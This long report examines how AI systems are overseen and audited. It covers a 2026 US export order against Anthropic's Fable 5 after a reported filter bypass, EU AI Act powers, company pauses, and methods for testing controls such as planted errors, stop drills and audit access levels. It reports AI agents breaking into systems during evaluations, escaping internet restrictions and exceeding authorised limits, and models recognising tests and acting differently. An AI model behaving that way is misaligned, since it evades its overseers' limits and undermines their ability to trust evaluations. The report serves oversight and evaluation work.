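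A wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so the harm is mostly that the answer is worse. This mainly affects programmers and security staff, whose questions look most like attacks, so an average across all sessions understates the effect on them.

Two months later Anthropic relaxed the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. An outsider cannot tell from that figure whether the filter became more precise or just more lenient. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the same set of harmful and harmless requests through both versions and count how many harmful requests each allowed and how many harmless ones each blocked.

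### What Anthropic promised

The letter of 30 June gives three commitments as the basis for lifting the controls. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic will look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement also offers officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, lets them test the safeguards before release, and promises computing power for government research.

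The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The earlier letter of 26 June was just as open-ended. It let Lutnick change the list of approved Mythos 5 users at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

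### Is using a model an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, sets out the two legal grounds the department relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department had often sent these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to makers of chips bound for China. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the former State Department legal adviser Brian Egan calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

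Both grounds depend on whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they have. The export rules cover a "release" that reveals controlled technology, typically by handing over source code, but a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the code. The department had also said in three published opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

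The government could answer in two ways. First, it could argue that access might eventually give away the technology, because someone could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on its replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Second, the government could argue that an individual reply could count as controlled technology if it contained what someone needed to build a cyberweapon, a position Rozenshtein considers arguable. On that reading, a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such replies, which is the technical question on which the two sides disagreed.

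Rozenshtein concludes that the authority was plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The second ground looks especially weak as a basis for a worldwide ban, because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries and the order also applied to Canadians using the model for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

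No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel it, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An 18-day order can easily end before a judge decides whether it was lawful, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

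On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress signed the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), which contained 12 questions for Lutnick. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the date when officials first raised their concerns, and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. At his hearing in July, Kessler said that the kind of letter used to impose the order does not need the interagency review that a licence application goes through. He added that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary scheme for testing models before release that the president set up by executive order on 2 June.

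The department can act quickly and still publish its reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule due for publication on 19 November, takes effect immediately, but it explains its purpose and exceptions and invites comments for 60 days. It restricts the supply of advanced chips' computing power to companies based in countries such as China. Since its main provisions concern chips and data centres, it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

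### Was the order justified?

Supporters of the order can first point to the harm that would have followed if the filters had failed. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If criminals used such a model to break into a power company, blocking their next request would not undo the attack, whereas a government can reverse a shutdown. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. No statute gave them a power designed to stop a dangerous model, so they used the quickest one available. The order also got results, since Fable 5 came back with a better filter and the government gained a promise of earlier access to future models.

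A narrower order might not have worked either. Officials could have told Anthropic to keep Fable 5 running but have it refuse all cybersecurity requests. That would have relied on the filters to recognise those requests, and their ability to do so was in doubt. California's DMV avoided this problem when it banned Waymo from whole freeways.

But the order may have removed very little danger. If several other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could use one of them. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had reached. That is a good reason to worry about a universal jailbreak, but Amazon had not reported one. Anthropic argues that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release a new one, and many security experts told Herrera and Nolan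 much the same. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix their own security weaknesses.

The choice of company also weakens the government's case. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary celebrated the export order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an official who complained that everybody had called Anthropic a bad actor. Sacks denies that the earlier dispute played a part, and the technical concern may well have been sincere. But the government did not publish its reasons, and the order targeted one company that officials already disliked, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a safety measure or a punishment.

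Anthropic handled it badly too. Uren criticises the company for dismissing the government's concerns, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Agreeing to a two-day pause while CAISI tested the bypass would have been much less damaging to Anthropic than 18 days offline.

A short emergency stop was defensible given what officials knew on 12 June, but the case for the rest of what the government did is much weaker. Within a few days it could have established whether the bypass enabled anything that other models could not do, and published at least that finding. It could also have let verified organisations keep access to Mythos 5 from the start, rather than allowing it two weeks later. An emergency order should expire after a fixed period unless the government gives reasons for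 renewing it, and someone outside the department should review those reasons.

The order may also discourage reports like the one it was based on. Amazon found a weakness and told Anthropic and the government, which is what researchers should do. If such a report can lead to a product being withdrawn within a day, companies have a reason to test or share less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government.

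### The European Commission's powers

European users lost access to Fable 5 through a decision that involved no European authority. Nolan quotes French politicians who concluded that another country can "unplug" infrastructure it controls. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had its own powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act, which it exercises through its AI Office.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
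|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and further information | To assess whether the developer complies with the Act |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate |
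| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For an intentional or negligent breach, including refusing access or ignoring a required measure |

"Systemic risk" means the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can require a developer to reduce such a risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also settle a case by making the developer's commitments legally binding. Under that procedure, Anthropic's promises to Lutnick would have been published and legally binding, and a breach would have led to a defined penalty.

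The developer generally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules for cases that could end in a fine, and those rules will largely determine how quickly the Commission can act and how much of the file a developer sees.

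If the Commission had received Amazon's report under these powers, it could have asked Anthropic for its test results and tried the bypass itself. Its decision would have been better founded, but would probably have come after the vulnerability was fixed. The ordinary procedure would have been far too slow if the danger had been real and immediate, so the Commission's use of the exception for urgent cases matters a great deal. A withdrawal from the EU market would at least be easier to carry out than Lutnick's order, because a company can estimate a user's location much more easily than their nationality.

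### When a developer stops itself

A developer has better information than any government and can stop its own model faster. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In July its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

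OpenAI paused more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past internet restrictions on 20 September, and that OpenAI responded by pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

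Unlike the Fable 5 order, these pauses took no service away from customers who relied on it, because OpenAI could act on a worrying test result before the public had the model. But the company decides what counts as worrying, how long a pause lasts and when the problem is solved. It faces competitors who may not pause, and it can change its mind without telling anyone.

Anyone could confirm that Fable 5 was offline by trying to use it, but outsiders can check very little of OpenAI's announcement. They can't send a question to a model OpenAI never released, and they can't easily see whether a particular training run has stopped, because the company's data centres also do other work. The public has to trust the announcement unless someone inside can inspect the records.

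### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within an AI company with continuing access to its models and records. Amodei proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

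On 12 June, an evaluator of this kind could have run Amazon's technique on Fable 5, compared the output with what Mythos 5 and rival models produced, and told both Anthropic and the government whether it exposed anything new. That would probably have taken only hours, since the models and the report already existed. At OpenAI, she could check a promised pause against the logs of which training runs used the computers, and read the test results that led the company to shelve a model.

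Outside testers have already found some problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. It also describes a fourth, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The UK's AI Security Institute found that incident in its own testing and reported it. But outside testers see a model only during the test, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. Someone with continuing access could also examine how a model behaves in ordinary internal use.

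An embedded evaluator's usefulness depends on the terms of her access. If the company can end her contract, choose which systems she sees and approve what she publishes, she has much the same conflict of interest as New York's hiring auditors. She would need the right to report urgent findings to a regulator without the company's permission, and someone other than the company should pay her. She would also need protection from government retaliation, because officials who had already decided to withdraw a model might not welcome her report that the bypass was harmless.

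## How to test whether an intervention point works

An evaluator inside an AI company could check the computer logs to see whether a promised pause happened. Any organisation can similarly test its controls by finding or creating cases in which they should act and counting how often they do. Audits often examine only the model. New York's hiring audits, for example, measure whom the software selects but not whether managers ever overrule it.

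Manheim and Homewood argue that an organisation has to make the case that its oversight is good enough for a particular risk, and that pointing to a human in the loop is not enough. They suggest writing down which risks each control addresses, what it needs in order to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The possible failures are the most useful part for a tester, because each one can be tested. If the invented housing office writes that its clerks might approve flags without reading the file, a tester can check whether they do.

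### Appeals, and the refusals nobody appealed

Suppose the office refuses 10,000 claims in a year, 1,500 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 10% appeal, as do 2% of those rightly refused. The tribunal then gets 150 appeals that should succeed and 170 that should fail. If it decides them all correctly, it reverses 150 of the 320 refusals, or 47%.

The true error rate is 15%. A journalist might take the 47% to mean that the office is wrong nearly half the time, and the office could reply that tribunals overturn only 1.5% of its refusals. Although both figures are accurate, neither is close to the error rate. Real appeals in Robodebt and Medicare Advantage raised the same difficulty.

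The reversal rate can also move in the wrong direction. In the table below, the office changes how people appeal but does not change the model.

| | Vague refusal letter | Letter lists the household members counted | Appeal form demands original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 150 | 300 | 60 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Reversal rate | 47% | 64% | 26% |
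| True error rate | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 1,350 | 1,200 | 1,440 |

Measured by its reversal rate, the office looks worse after sending the clearer letter, which helps 150 more people, and better after demanding documents, which deters 90 people with good cases. A manager whose bonus depends on a low reversal rate would choose to demand documents.

Re-reviewing a random sample of refusals avoids this problem. A fresh reviewer decides 400 of the 10,000 refused claims again, chosen at random whether or not the person appealed. If 60 of the refusals turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a margin of error at 95% confidence of 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 percentage points. The office has therefore probably made between 1,150 and 1,850 wrong refusals. Since the tribunal corrected 150, appeals fix between 8% and 13% of the errors, which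 is a much better measure of the appeals system than the reversal rate.

The margin depends almost entirely on the sample size. A national agency with a million refusals could get the same precision from 400 files, but it would need 1,600 to halve the margin. The margin is wider for small groups within the sample. If only 40 of the 400 claimants are disabled, a 15% error rate among them has a margin of about 11 points, so the office should draw extra files from any group it is worried about.

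The reviewer also has to be able to find the error. In the original example, the population register still listed the claimant's former partner at her address. A reviewer who reads the same file will see two incomes and agree with the refusal. To find the error, they need to phone the claimant or check with the landlord. Because these checks are slow, it is better to do them properly for 400 people than badly for 4,000.

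Mixing some approved claims in with the refused ones keeps reviewers from knowing what the office decided, and reveals people who got support they were not entitled to. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 5% of the sound refusals and miss 10% of the bad ones, and 15% of refusals are actually bad, the review will put the figure at nearly 18%. Giving some files to two reviewers separately shows how often they disagree.

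The office needs a separate test of whether it learns from its errors. It could record the reason for every reversal and, six months later, submit an invented claim that raises the same problem. If the system refuses that claim too, the original appeal corrected only one person's decision.

### Planting errors for staff to catch

The clerks are supposed to reject bad flags, but the office doesn't know how many bad flags there are. It can find out how well the clerks do by planting some. If it mixes 200 flags that it knows to be wrong into several months of ordinary work and the clerks catch 60, they have missed 70% of the planted flags.

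If the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones, the office can now estimate how many errors the model made and how many the clerks stopped. The 1,500 wrong refusals are the 70% that got past the clerks, so the model must have made about 2,140 wrong recommendations, of which the clerks stopped about 640. That is a real benefit, but a claimant told that "a human reviews every decision" would expect the clerks to stop far more.

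The total doesn't show the most useful result, which is how often clerks catch a wrong flag when the file contains evidence against it and how often they do when it doesn't. Suppose 100 of the planted files contained a document that contradicted the flag, such as a landlord's letter, and the other 100 didn't. The clerks might catch 55 of the first hundred and five of the second. Training or more time could help with files like the first hundred, but closer attention won't help with the second, because the clerk needs a fact that isn't in the file.

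A clerk who rejected every recommendation would catch all 200 wrong ones, so the office must also count how often clerks reject correct ones. The test should not harm real claimants, so the planted files should belong to invented people, and the software should hold back the letter once the clerk has decided. Researchers in Allegheny County thought it unethical to show staff false scores about real children, so they had to rely on an accidental fault.

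Airports have used planted errors to test screeners for more than twenty years. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who reports it gets a message that the threat was artificial, and one who misses it finds out immediately. The system records both hits and misses.

Laboratory evidence suggests why frequent planted threats might help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything stop looking hard. Planted threats make finds more common, so they may improve screeners' performance. The test may then overstate how well screeners would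 do in a week without planted threats. Reading a benefits file is a different task from searching a picture, so the effect on clerks could be larger or smaller.

A projected image tests only the person at the airport X-ray screen, while an undercover tester also tests the body scanner, the pat-down and what staff do after an alarm. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had carried mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The housing office's equivalent would be an invented claimant who applies, gets refused, rings the helpline and tries to appeal. New York State's auditors did something similar by ringing the city's complaint line about hiring software, and they mostly failed to reach the right department.

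Clerks may resent being tested with fake files and start hunting for them. The exercise should be easier to accept if the institution tells clerks in advance that some files are planted, and uses the results to change the procedure instead of disciplining individuals. The fakes also have to look ordinary, because someone will soon notice a pattern such as every planted claimant being born on the first of the month.

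### Timed stop drills

Many systems have an off switch that nobody has used under pressure. A stop drill starts with a simulated fault and ends when the system no longer affects people. Suppose the housing office receives 20 claims an hour, and at 10 a.m. the model begins refusing all of them.

| Time | What happens in the drill |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The alert arrives by e-mail |
| 10:25 | The manager reads it |
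| 10:55 | She finds out who may order a shutdown |
| 11:10 | A technician switches the model off |
| 12:00 | Someone remembers that the refusal letters are still printing, and stops them |

The technician needed a few seconds to use the switch, but the model ran for 70 minutes and refused about 23 claims, and the letters kept printing for another 50 minutes. Testing only the switch would have missed nearly all of the delay, which came from reading an e-mail, finding the right person and forgetting the printer. Knight Capital's staff lost 45 minutes partly because nobody had told them when to disconnect.

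The drill should continue after the system is stopped, to measure how fast the backlog grows. If 160 claims arrive each day and the clerks can process 60 by hand, the backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 1,000 in two working weeks. The delay also harms people waiting for rent money. Knowing this figure lets a manager judge how long a shutdown is tolerable. Without it, the manager may hesitate to order one.

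CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, says examiners were asking lenders whether they had controls such as kill switches. By October they were asking how banks could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, an article on guidance from a US bank regulator, recommends adding AI scenarios to tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. Such an exercise could reveal that two managers each think the other has authority, but it would not reveal that the switch is broken.

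An automatic control is easier to test many times. The housing office could have a rule that blocks any flag based on a register entry more than six months old. A tester sends it 300 such flags, and it blocks every one. If the block failed on average once in every 100 attempts, there would still be a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of this result. The test therefore makes a failure rate much above 1% unlikely, but doesn't rule out lower rates. If the office relies on the block 5,000 times a year, a 1% failure rate would let through about 50 bad flags.

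If no trial fails, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred tests on a quiet day provide little evidence about the last day of the month, when the server is overloaded.

Nobody will run 300 drills that involve a manager and a technician. After ten drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Such drills are worth holding because they reveal faults and measure delays, but an organisation shouldn't present a handful of them as proof that its shutdown procedure is reliable.

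### How far inside an auditor needs to see

All the tests so far need only the model's outputs and the office's own records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors of AI systems often need much more. They distinguish several kinds of access, which the table applies to the housing office.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she might find at the housing office |
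|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Two claims that differ only in postcode get different scores |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal values, such as probabilities | Many refusals are close calls that the office treats as certain |
| White-box | Sees the weights and can analyse or retrain the model | An odd combination of entries produces an absurd score |
| Outside-the-box | Sees training data, documents, code and internal tests | The vendor trained the model on past refusals |

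A basic weakness of black-box testing is that the auditor has to guess where the failures are, because nobody can try every input. Her guesses then shape what she finds. If she has the weights, she can calculate how a small change in each input would move the output and use that to direct the search. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the best attacks on closed language models by working on an open model first. White-box access also lets an auditor retrain a model on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability returns. She can test a filter separately from the model behind it, too, which would have been useful in the argument over Claude Fable 5.

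Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can pose as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but a clean result covers only the conversations she tried. With white-box access, she can check whether the user's politics can be inferred from the model's internal computations. If not, she has much stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers to them. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect, and a full understanding of a large model remains out of reach.

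*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum that auditors should have. It defends black-box tests because they work on any kind of model and examine the actual product. They are also easy to repeat. The paper calls the results "guaranteed" to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a model that might recognise a test. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that more access allows more scrutiny.

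Much of the debate has been about how much outside scrutiny companies will accept. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly been voluntary and black-box.

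An auditor who has one day to examine the housing office's model should spend it reading documents. The model's two big faults are that it learned from past refusals and relies on an outdated register, and she could find both in the paperwork without inspecting the weights. White-box access is more valuable for a general-purpose model, which can fail in more ways than anyone can list.

Developers' most serious objection to deeper access is that the weights might leak. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk:

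- The auditor runs her analyses through an interface that never lets her copy the weights.
- She develops her tests on a mock version, and the company runs them on the real model.
- She works in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

They also point out that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, because competitors keep trying to hire them.

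Later proposals tie the confidence auditors can express to the access they have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* uses two terms from accounting. An auditor needs a minimum level of access to give "reasonable assurance", and without it can give only "limited assurance". Giving auditors access to the weights carries the highest security risk, but restricting that access removes assurance about the model itself. Auditors should therefore state in their reports what they could access, so that readers do not mistake an audit based on a week of sending questions for a full inspection.

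*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* also proposes giving auditors incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. These may be more useful than the model's weights for testing a control, because they can show whether anybody acted on the last alarm. The paper describes trials of secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where an auditor's test and a company's model can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, but so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

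### Proving which model made a decision

An auditor can approve one model and the office can then run another. Kroll and colleagues' idea of a sealed fingerprint deals with part of this problem, and a zero-knowledge proof extends it to individual decisions. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before using the model, the vendor combines its weights with a long random number and puts the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The office publishes the string. This is the commitment. Changing even one weight would produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the weights.
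2. When a claim arrives, the vendor's computer calculates the score and expresses every step of the calculation as part of a huge system of equations.
3. From these equations it produces a proof that it knows weights which match the published string and which turn this claim into this score.
4. The tribunal's computer checks the proof against the string, the claim and the score. It never sees the weights.

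Many proof systems let a short check cover millions of calculations by encoding them as a polynomial, an expression such as *x*³ + 2*x* + 5 but far longer. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most. If the checker picks a point at random from more than 10⁷⁰ possibilities, a false calculation will almost certainly give a different value there from the correct one. Extra random numbers in the proof keep the weights hidden.

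According to *Beyond Training (2026)*, such a proof establishes that a specific model produced this output from this input. It does not establish that the model is fair or that the clerk read the file. Nor does it establish that the input was true, so it would not help the claimant with the outdated register entry. The proof is useful mainly alongside an audit. If an auditor tests the model behind the published string and finds it acceptable, each later proof shows a claimant that her score came from that model and not from a cheaper or harsher one.

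The time a proof takes depends greatly on the size of the model. According to *Toward Web 4.0 (2026)*, one system proves a calculation by VGG-16, an older image recogniser, in 2.2 seconds. At that speed, proofs for all 10,000 of the housing office's refusals would take about six hours. The office's scoring model is probably smaller than VGG-16, so its proofs would probably take less time.

The same system needs 150 seconds per token, or piece of a word, to prove the output of a fairly small language model with 8 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token refusal letter would take about 21 hours to prove. *DiFR (2025)* cites an estimate that a different system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, because the model runs again for each new token.

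A cryptographic proof of a model's run is much faster to check than to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference (2026)* reports 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight model and 2.4 seconds to verify it, so a tribunal would not need a data centre to check the proof. The paper proposes a scheme that takes milliseconds, but its security rests on an assumption about how distinguishable the internal values of neural networks are, instead of on standard cryptography. Its proofs also include some of the model's weights. *Beyond Training* concludes that proofs for the largest models still need research and development, and none of the four vendors it examined sells them.

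A simpler option is for the housing office to publish the string, keep the logs and let a trusted auditor rerun 300 randomly chosen claims on the committed model. If the office had used a different model for even 5% of claims, and that model gave different scores, the auditor would almost certainly catch it. The vendor must trust the auditor with the model's weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra effort when the vendor trusts no one with the weights, or when claimants have good reason not to trust the auditor.

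### Whether anyone can act on the results

A test that finds seven in ten errors getting through is useless if nobody acts on the result. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, a US bank regulator, defined "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". It depends on their incentives, competence and influence.

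The housing office can check for all of these. Its deputy director has little incentive to criticise the model if her budget depends on the savings it makes. A lawyer who can't read a table of error rates lacks the competence to criticise it. Influence is the easiest to fake, but the office can measure it by listing every objection from the past year, what changed as a result and how long the change took. If reviewers raised 20 problems and the office changed nothing, either the objections were poor or nobody had to listen, and reading a few of the objections should show which. The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt were independent and right, but they had no influence beyond the individual debts they ruled on.

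In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. It also recommends that banks check a vendor's model against real outcomes even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

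But the new text is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a bank that averaged its customers' incomes as Robodebt did could probably argue that it was not using a "model".

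The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed them on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence.) One of the framework's six headings is assurance, which the OCC describes as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". The framework bases the level of risk on the consequences of a failure, so a simple rule-based program that can move money may need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos.

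According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for misbehaving agents among the framework's themes. These are the right things to look for, but the framework creates no new requirements, so it doesn't oblige a bank to test staff with a planted error or practice stopping an agent. An examiner who wants more than a policy document can still ask when the bank last held a stop drill and how many minutes it took.

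### What the tests miss

A random sample can miss rare harms. Suppose one refusal in 2,000 leads to the eviction of someone who is seriously ill. The office's 10,000 refusals will include about five such cases, but there is an 82% chance that a sample of 400 contains none. Reviewing thousands more files to find them would be wasteful. The office could instead start from the city's eviction records and trace evictions back to the refusals that led to them.

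Test results also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 15% to 20%, which means 500 more wrong refusals a year. If the office re-reviews 400 refusals before the update and 400 after, the margin of error on the difference is slightly more than five points, so the office could easily attribute the increase to chance. It would do better to run the same old claims through both versions and send a reviewer only the ones whose outcome changed. That isolates the effect of the update, although it won't detect a change in the people who apply.

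The office has to know when a system has been updated. Steptoe notes that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes through new versions, new instructions or a third party's modifications, and National Law Review warns that vendors may change a model without changing the contract. A control can also stop working when the model stays the same but its use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that deals with a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This assumes someone is there to notice if something goes wrong, but there may be nobody once the car carries only parcels.

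The hardest problem is a system that behaves differently because someone is testing it. Even fairly simple software can do this. Regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. The housing office's scoring model has no such feature, but its vendor could produce a similar result by adjusting the model to do well on test claims the vendor has already seen. The office should therefore keep its test claims secret and replace them regularly.

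Large language models can recognise signs that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the figure for the human comparison group was 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the most capable models, and newer ones may do better. The experiment measured only recognition. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it, although Rost writes that recent models do adjust their behaviour.

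White-box access might help a little. An auditor could look inside the model for signs that it recognises tests, as Casper and colleagues suggest doing for a user's politics. If the model's activations did not distinguish tests from real use, its test results would be easier to believe. But if the model recognises tests as well as Gemini did, the auditor should expect its activations to distinguish the two.

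A more direct method is to make the test part of ordinary work. Suppose the housing office uses a language model to answer claimants' questions. An auditor writes 1,000 questions from invented claimants, sends a random half through the usual test environment and slips the other half into the live service. If the model gives unlawful advice in two of the 500 test answers and 20 of the 500 live ones, the questions are unlikely to explain the difference, because they were assigned at random. Something about the setting changed the model's behaviour, and the office should rely on the live results. The office can run this test because a false housing claim is harmless. Nobody could safely use the same method to test whether a model would attack a hospital's network.
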